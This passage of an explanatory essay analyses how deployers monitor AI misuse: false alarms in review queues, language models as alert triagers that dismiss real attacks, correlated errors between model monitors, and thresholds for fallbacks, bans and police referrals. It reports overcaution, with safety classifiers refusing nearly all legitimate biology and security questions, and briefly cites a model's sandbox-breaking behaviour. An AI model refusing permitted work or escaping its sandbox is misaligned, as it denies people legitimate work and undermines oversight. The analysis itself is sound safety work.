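Most of the fall in precision follows from the higher proportion of false alarms. The first group wrongly escalated about 20% of its false alarms. Someone who made mistakes at the same rates as that group on seven true alarms and 43 false ones would have a precision of about 39%. The second group's extra time, about 40%, is better evidence that false alarms themselves hinder the work. The experiment also can't rule out an increase in missed attacks. The second group escalated a smaller average share of true alarms, 69% against 78%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and each person in that group saw only seven true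 alarms.

In the million-task example, 99.1% of the alerts in the reviewers' queue would be false. People seem to miss more targets when targets are that rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If the deployer's reviewers also missed 30%, they would wrongly clear 27 of the 90 flagged malicious tasks, and overall recall would fall from 90% to 63%.

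People also tend to miss the kinds of target that appear least often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who confirms several frauds a day might therefore overlook an early step towards a biological weapon.

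Searching an image is different from reading a transcript, and some of the errors in these experiments may come from participants pressing the "nothing there" button too quickly. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes a study closer to security work, in which Sawyer and Hancock gave three groups emails of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious. Participants were also worse at detecting malicious emails when such emails were rarer, though the effect seems to have appeared only in the 1% group.

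People who rarely see a real attack may also never learn what one looks like. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, Dutt, Ahn and colleagues trained 38 people to spot threats in lists of network events. After each list, the trainees learned how many threats they had caught or missed, but not which ones. Threats made up 12% of the events for one group and 52% for the other. Both groups then took a test in which 32% of the events were threats. The group trained on rare threats caught 37% of them, and the other group caught 81%. The first group had paid more attention to an unreliable clue, the word "malicious" in the descriptions.

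### Distrust and fatigue

People also adjust to how reliable they think an alarm is. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises earlier experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The operators obeyed it at about those rates. When they had too little information to check the alarms, they tended to obey or ignore all of them.

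Ignoring an alarm can be very expensive. In 2013, a new malware detector at the US retailer Target raised an alarm about software designed to steal customers' card data. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of it. Target's staff had also turned off the detector's ability to delete malicious files automatically.

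Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews with 21 practitioners from seven security teams help explain why analysts are sceptical of alerts. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't turn off the alert rule because it might catch a real attack.

An engineer at a firm that monitors other companies' networks said that most of its analysts reported a lot of alarms to customers because they were afraid not to.

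The effects of fatigue are harder to show. Alahmadi and colleagues describe tedious checking and pressure to close cases, which can plausibly wear people down. But the two groups in the 2023 experiment gave similar ratings of mental effort and frustration. Both got faster during the session, which could mean that they were learning or that they were tired. The session lasted less than an hour, so it provides little evidence about how analysts fare after months on the job. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem.

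Shorter shifts and fewer alerts should help a tired reviewer. But a reviewer who has learned that nearly every alert is false will still expect the next one to be false, even when rested, until the monitor improves or the alerts include enough evidence to check. A reviewer who has rarely seen a real attack needs practice on examples.

### Reviewing an agent's run

The alarms in the 2023 experiment fitted on one page, and people judged each in about 20 seconds. An agent's run can contain hundreds of tool calls, some of which only a specialist would understand, so ten minutes may well be too short.

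Analysts can make the right decision about an alert without correctly explaining it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave each of 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own workplace and 30 minutes to judge them. The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, but gave a correct explanation only 22 times. A correct explanation matters if the deployer later has to justify a ban, or if the next case looks similar but has a different cause.

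The case most like the hired tester's was a scheduled scan for security flaws, which had set off 15 alerts. All 12 analysts recognised it as harmless, and eight could explain why, because the company's database of equipment identified the machine as a scanner. In other cases, analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database and they hadn't found it in time. A reviewer at a model's developer is worse off, because the contract that would clear a tester probably isn't in any of the developer's records.

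The base rate is also a problem for human review. Four of the six cases were false alarms, and in five of their 48 decisions on those cases, the analysts judged the alarm to be real. If reviewers made that mistake equally often in the million-task example, they would confirm about 1,040 honest tasks a day as malicious, along with at most 90 that really were.

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own security team reviews the alerts, and it is more likely to have the contract. But the customer must also staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security pointed out. A customer whose employees run 10,000 tasks a day would get about 100 alerts from the example monitor, enough to occupy two people full time. At a flag rate of 0.05%, it would get five, which would take less than an hour to review. The provider doesn't pay for those hours, so it has less reason to keep false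 alarms down, and the customer might respond by ignoring alerts.

### Grouping, planted cases and appeals

Reviewing accounts instead of individual alerts can save a lot of work. If 50 hired testers cause 1,000 of the day's false alarms, checking each tester's permission once would clear an average of 20 alerts. But a reviewer who has cleared an account may also clear alerts caused by a thief who later steals it.

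In Canale's simulation, analysts grouped all the alerts about a person, device or service within 24 hours into one file. If they read only the ten highest-scoring files each day, they found 25% of the attacks using conventional rules and 46% using a method that also passed suspicion between linked entities, such as a laptop and the account logged in to it. However, using these links also put more entities under suspicion. Canale's recommended system opened 4.3 files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 without the links.

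To counter the effect of rarity, a deployer can plant known malicious runs in the queue. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of weapons into the scans of passengers' bags, then display a message when the screener spots one, saying it was a test.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted cases on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted cases with feedback to 250 real ones made the students better at finding the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. But when there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the planted cases. Planting familiar jailbreaks would therefore do little to help reviewers notice a new kind of attack.

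Other evidence is less favourable. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of common targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Planting cases also adds a lot of review work. To raise the malicious share of the example queue from 0.9% to 10%, the deployer would have to plant about 1,020 runs a day, or 21 more shifts of review. A few planted runs would be enough to measure how often reviewers miss attacks, as long as reviewers can't tell that the runs are fake.

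Appeals provide feedback on real decisions. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%. The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of users. The figures cover all bans, not only those for misuse.

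The 42,000 reversals are useful examples of probable mistakes, but analysts can't use them to calculate the share of bans that were wrong, because some honest users never appeal and some dishonest users appeal successfully. Appeals also don't help analysts find missed attacks, because attackers the monitor missed have no ban to appeal.

### Language models as first reviewers

A deployer can also have a language model review the alerts first and pass on only the suspicious ones. This has worked well on small test sets. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 98 of 100 alerts, half of them real, and 34 of 35 in a second set. Its one mistake there was dismissing one of only five real attacks.

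Models have done much worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario and let it search the surrounding logs. Of these alerts, 225 were related to the attack. They tested five common ways of organising the model's work, and in each one the model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

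The models often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that the alert was harmless. One version, which chose each search based on the results of the last one, dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30% when they found something. Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one version, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong.

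Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One agent commits to a conclusion, another challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the earlier versions did. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18% that were real.

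That is a big improvement, but the test contained few harmless alerts that looked convincingly like attacks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating every alert from them would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. A hired tester scanning a website would set off the same rules as a thief.

In Canale's simulation, which included harmless activity that resembled attacks, language models removed about 90% of the false positives but also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected. At those rates, a model in the million-task example would leave reviewers about 1,050 alerts (22 shifts of work), including alerts for 50 to 62 of the 100 malicious tasks. Raising the monitor's threshold left 960 alerts, including those for 69 malicious tasks, if its scores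 follow the assumed curves. A deployer should therefore check that a model reviewer does better than a stricter threshold before paying for one.

Limiting which alerts the model could close helped a good deal. In Canale's full system, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it was at least 90% confident. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 missed none of the remaining 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it missed four attacks.

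### Whether the model repeats the monitor's mistakes

Neither Canale nor Tsegai and colleagues measured whether a model reviewer makes the same mistakes as a monitor of user intent. The alerts they studied came mostly from rules and statistical detectors, which work very differently from a language model. A deployer's monitor may be a language model that reads the same record as the reviewer, so its errors are probably more like the reviewer's than those of rules and statistical detectors are.

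Research on models that grade answers suggests that their errors overlap substantially. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Choosing a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making decisions tended to be wrong in the same places.

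Even a modest correlation between two monitors' errors matters when false positives are rare. In the earlier example, where the errors were independent, the second monitor passed on about 100 of the first one's 9,999 false alarms. With a correlation of 0.21, it would pass on about 2,180.

The reviewer may also miss the same attacks. In Tsegai and colleagues' study, all five versions of GPT-4.1 dismissed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have dismissed only about nine of the same alerts. Still, 88% of the attack alerts were caught by at least one version, so their mistakes were far from identical.

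New information should reduce this overlap. When Canale removed the tables that linked people to their devices and roles, one model's recall fell from 30% to 21%. A deployer's equivalent might be a customer's list of approved security tests, which a model could search before closing an alert.

People would still need to check a sample of the alerts that the model closes. With the error rates from Canale's simulation, 28 to 40 of the roughly 9,000 alerts closed each day would be malicious. A random sample of 300 would take 50 hours to review and contain about one malicious alert. Real cases would be even rarer than in the original queue and probably easier for a reviewer to miss.

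## Choosing a response under uncertainty about intent

A deployer often has to respond to an alert without knowing what the user intends, and letting the task continue is also a response. The best choice depends on how likely the user is to be malicious and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When a suspicion justifies acting

Let p be the chance that a flagged user is malicious. Let H be the harm that a response averts if he is, and C the cost of the same response if he is honest. Intervening does more good than harm, on average, when

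p × H > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives

p ÷ (1 − p) > C ÷ H

The left side is the odds of malice, so the deployer should intervene when those odds exceed the harm done by a wrong intervention divided by the harm prevented by a right one. In the million-task example, where misuse is so rare that the monitor's precision is 0.9%, the odds after a flag are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. A response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents when the user is a thief is more than 111 times the harm it does to an honest user.

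The table applies the rule to an agent that someone has asked to probe a login page. The dollar figures are invented.

| Response | Cost to an honest tester | Harm averted if the user is a thief | Chance of malice needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fallback to a weaker model | $2 | $1,000 | 0.2% |
| Seven-day suspension | $500 | $5,000 | 9% |
| Permanent ban | $5,000 | $10,000 | 33% |

An alert with a 0.9% chance of being right justifies the fallback, which averts about $9 of harm per alert and costs honest users about $2. It doesn't justify a ban, which would avert about $89 per alert and cost honest users nearly $5,000. Adding the second monitor from the earlier example, which read the same record, raised precision to 7.6%, which is still too low for a suspension. If the owner of the login page told the deployer that it had hired nobody, that would probably be enough to justify the fallback,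 a suspension or a ban.

The harm a response prevents (H) can be much smaller than the harm the user intends. If three out of four banned thieves open another account, a ban prevents only a quarter of the harm.

For catastrophic misuse, the rule depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a biological weapon would do $10 billion of damage, and one answer to a malicious user has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. Withholding the answer from that user averts $10,000 of expected harm, so a fallback that costs $2 is justified if the odds that the user is malicious are at least 1:5,000. If the chance is one in a billion, withholding the answer averts only $10, and the odds must be at least 1:5. People who agree on how likely users are to be malicious may still disagree about blocking biology questions because they estimate this chance differently.

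Monitors can help by estimating how serious the harm would be. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after it responds, reporting the kind of harm, a priority score for human review and whether it refused. At a 1% false-positive rate, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the benchmark is another classifier, these figures don't show how many malicious users the system catches. But the system mostly missed low-priority cases, where a miss does less harm.

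### What a fallback costs and prevents

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with attempts to extract the model's abilities in order to train a competitor. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and it would tell users each time. It had made the classifiers stricter than it would have liked so that it could release the model sooner.

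Fallback rates varied widely around the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects reports from organisations that tried to test Fable 5. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist could therefore lose access to the model for almost all of her work while most other users noticed nothing.

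Vals AI's results also give a rough idea of how much a fallback hurts honest users compared with a refusal. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus therefore answered about 38% of all the questions correctly in Fable's place, and an honest scientist with questions like these would barely notice the switch.

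For the same reason, a fallback may do little to stop a malicious user. It prevents only harm that requires the stronger model. A thief who needs an ordinary password-guessing script may get it from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stop him. The fallback is a much greater obstacle to someone who needs an agent to find unknown flaws in a well-defended system.

Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. The August change that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing mostly removed what Anthropic calls a safety margin, meaning very likely harmless requests that it blocks anyway. Anthropic defended the broad early version by saying that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

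In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its coding agent to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. This was partly because Anthropic had decided to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the drop doesn't show that the classifiers got that much better at recognising honest users. Penetration testing and writing exploits still triggered a fallback to the weaker model, even for hired testers. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

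A more capable model, by contrast, calls for more caution. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking. This is consistent with the decision rule, since a weaker suspicion is enough to justify withholding a model's help when a malicious user could do more harm with it.

The design of a fallback also affects how much it disrupts legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can cause a fallback even if the user's own request was harmless. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

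To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. It does this in biology, for example, where it says false positives are among the least common, but not in cybersecurity. An honest user who triggers one block pays very little, but the charges add up for an attacker who tries hundreds of rewordings.

### Suspending and banning accounts

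A suspension also stops the harmless work on an account, so it needs better evidence than a fallback does. Without safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation instead of one user. Suppose a company's product has 200 users, one of whom is a thief who would do $5,000 of harm, and each honest user would lose $500 of work in a seven-day suspension. Suspending the organisation would make the 199 honest users lose $99,500 of work, so it wouldn't be justified even if the deployer were certain that one user was a thief.

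Deployers can also start with a mild sanction and see whether the user stops. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes such a scheme for people who try to find child sexual abuse material with ChatGPT. OpenAI interrupts the attempt with a warning, deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A wrongly flagged user loses access for a day, while further attempts after the warning give the deployer more evidence of malicious intent.

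Repeating a flagged action is evidence of malicious intent only if an honest user would have stopped, so it is weaker evidence against a hired tester, whose job is to repeat the action.

### Reporting a user to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Israel National News. Some employees urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account.

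On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

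The ban prevented very little harm because a person planning to shoot someone doesn't need a chatbot to do it. The conversations matter mainly as a warning, so only a response that reaches someone able to intervene, such as the police or her family, could have prevented much of the harm. A ban does more against a thief who needs the chatbot for the theft, at least until he finds another tool.

That doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have reported her based on what it knew in June 2025. Suppose that 1,000 accounts had looked equally worrying, that one of the users went on to kill eight people, and that a police visit would have had a one-in-four chance of preventing the killings. Reporting all 1,000 would have saved two lives on average and sent the police to 999 people who were not going to kill anyone. Many people would accept that if each visit was a short conversation, but fewer would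 if some visits led to jail. OpenAI hasn't published the number of comparable accounts, and we can't infer it from one case.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for the company to see an imminent risk, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read flagged conversations in context because automated systems may not fully capture intent. They pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation, with help from mental health and behavioural experts.

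From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported users to law enforcement more than 200 times. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Two published cases show that referrals can have very different outcomes.

A 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police visited the woman, who had been saving threatening messages he sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. Those messages are better evidence than anything in the chat, but OpenAI could not have obtained them.

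Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son. They then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection has some force, because a violent sentence may read differently if the chatbot had suggested writing a story. If the farmer is innocent, he was wrongly held for nearly two months.

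A referral therefore passes the question of intent to people who can investigate it, but the deployer can't control what they do to the user while they investigate, which makes C very hard to estimate. Anthropic has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two such reports within six weeks and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for making them.

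Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common because they rarely depend on what the user intended. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same period, 84% of which came from matching files against fingerprints of known images.

### Verifying users instead of guessing

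*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. To deal with such requests, OpenAI launched a pilot of its trusted-access scheme in February 2026, which collects evidence about the person before the request arrives.

The scheme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. Reviewers may ask applicants to prove their identity and to describe their organisation's security work and how it plans to use the model. They also consider the risk and whether the applicant can improve security more widely. Approval has two levels, Blue and Red.

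| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to | Everyone | Adults, companies and governments, after review | Approved organisations |
| Main uses | Secure coding and patching | Malware analysis, responding to attacks | Authorised attacks on systems, vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
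| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

Verification lowers the base rate, but it also gives users more powerful tools. Suppose it screens out nine in ten malicious applicants, leaving one malicious task in 100,000. The odds that a task flagged by the example monitor is malicious would then be about 1:1,100 instead of 1:111. If the extra abilities let a malicious user do ten times as much harm, the case for acting on the flag is as strong as it was before. So OpenAI keeps some safeguards even for Red users.

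An approved user can still be dishonest. A contractor who plans to sell the passwords he finds would pass every check on his identity and employer, and OpenAI can't tell from an application who will obey its rules.

A criminal can also steal an approved account. To limit this, OpenAI requires organisations using GPT-6 Cyber to list the network addresses their requests will come from. A stolen access key then won't work from the thief's own computer, though it would still work from a company machine the thief had taken over. OpenAI also bars approved organisations from reselling access or building it into products for their customers, whom it hasn't checked. The reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator can limit them to the staff who need them.

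### Who pays for each kind of mistake

Caution mainly harms people whose honest work resembles an attack. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 began rerouting questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Trusted access helps some of these people, but individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and Anthropic initially limited its less restricted Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. A freelance tester in Nairobi may be as honest as a bank's security team but have no way to prove it.

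Blocking legitimate work can also harm people who never use the model. Anthropic said its protein designers worked about ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5. If a classifier keeps a similar researcher from working at that speed, patients may wait longer for a treatment. A security defender who can't get a working exploit may be unable to check that a patch works, which leaves her customers exposed.

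The harm from missed misuse falls on people who had no say in it: the companies that extortionists break into, the customers whose data they sell and, in Tumbler Ridge, the families of the dead. A blocked researcher can complain, find another model or apply for access, but someone whose medical records are for sale has no comparable remedy. This is the best argument for accepting many false alarms when the response is mild. It's a much weaker argument for harsh responses, because a wrongly jailed user had no say either.

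The deployer chooses the threshold but bears only part of the harm from either kind of error, so lawsuits can change its incentives. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that safety staff had recommended contacting the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). More than 30 survivors and victims' families had already sued. The province's attorney general also asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

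If deployers expect to pay for missed attacks but not for mistaken reports, they will probably report more people than the rule would justify. Canada's privacy commissioner, quoted by paNOW, said the case raises the question of what duty organisations should have to disclose risks to the authorities. A legal duty with a stated threshold would at least mean that the company that might face the lawsuit doesn't decide when to report.

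### Telling users and hearing appeals

Telling users why a deployer intervened lets them correct mistakes, but it can also help malicious users avoid the monitor. Anthropic initially kept some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible for this reason, then apologised. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the statement, in which Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives, and that visible ones would cause more false alarms because they are easier to get around. It still decided that users should know about them. That seems right for fallbacks, since a scientist who doesn't know that a weaker model answered could trust the result too much.

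Notice of a sanction is less certain. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* states only that the company "may" tell users the details and reasons.

Appeals can make a harsh response easier to justify by reducing the loss from mistakes. In the table of invented figures, a wrongful ban costs a tester $5,000. If an appeal restored the account within a day and cut the loss to $500, the chance of malice needed to justify a ban would fall from 33% to 5%. If only half of the honest testers appealed, the average loss would be $2,750 and the threshold would be about 22%.

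Only about 3% of banned users appealed in the second half of 2024, according to figures in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the share has barely changed since. Many of the rest presumably knew they had broken a rule, or had plenty of other accounts. Some may have found the process difficult. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users they must log in to the banned account to reach the form, which could be hard for someone whose account has been stolen.

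An appeal can also provide evidence the monitor never had. For example, a tester can send the contract and the client's phone number, and the deployer can call the client using a number it looked up itself.

### Limits that don't depend on intent

A deployer can avoid judging individual users by applying the same limit to all of them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and would give teenagers less practical information about weapons even if they showed no sign of violent intent, as Rijo reports. Because such a limit also affects honest users, such as historians of terrorism, it must do them little harm. Without a flag, the odds that a task is malicious are the base rate, 1:9,999 in the million-task example, so the harm prevented per malicious task must be more than 9,999 times the harm done per honest one.

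Limits work better when an honest user can satisfy them easily and a thief can't. For the login page, a deployer could restrict the agent to systems whose ownership the user has proved. The deployer would issue a code and ask the user to publish it on the website or in the domain's records, much as companies that issue website certificates do. A tester could get the client to do this in a few minutes, but a thief would need to control the site already.

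The deployer then has to make sure that the agent can't leave the approved systems. OpenAI advises companies whose agents do sensitive security work to set network and file limits that work independently of the model, to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and to block actions whenever the review system is unavailable. A network limit that allows connections only to the client's addresses stops the thief's agent however convincing his story is, and it keeps an honest tester's agent from accidentally connecting to a neighbouring company's server.

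Limits on speed and volume can reduce harm on systems that the user has permission to test. A cap on password attempts would keep the honest tester from locking out thousands of customers, and a cap on downloads would let her show that she can reach the customer records by copying only some of them. The same caps would reduce how much the dishonest contractor could steal.

Deployers can also offer a narrow product instead of an open-ended agent. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. The customer gets much of the defensive benefit but can't direct the model at somebody else's login page. Someone who stole the code might still use the scan to find its flaws, unless the deployer also checks who owns the code.

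Proof of ownership doesn't always rule out misuse. An administrator who controls the company's website could publish the code without asking her employer. Someone could also develop an exploit on his own computer, using a copy of the login software, and then use it elsewhere. Biology has no real equivalent to proof of ownership, because nobody owns a virus the way a company owns its login page, so no owner's permission could show that an experiment is safe to help with.
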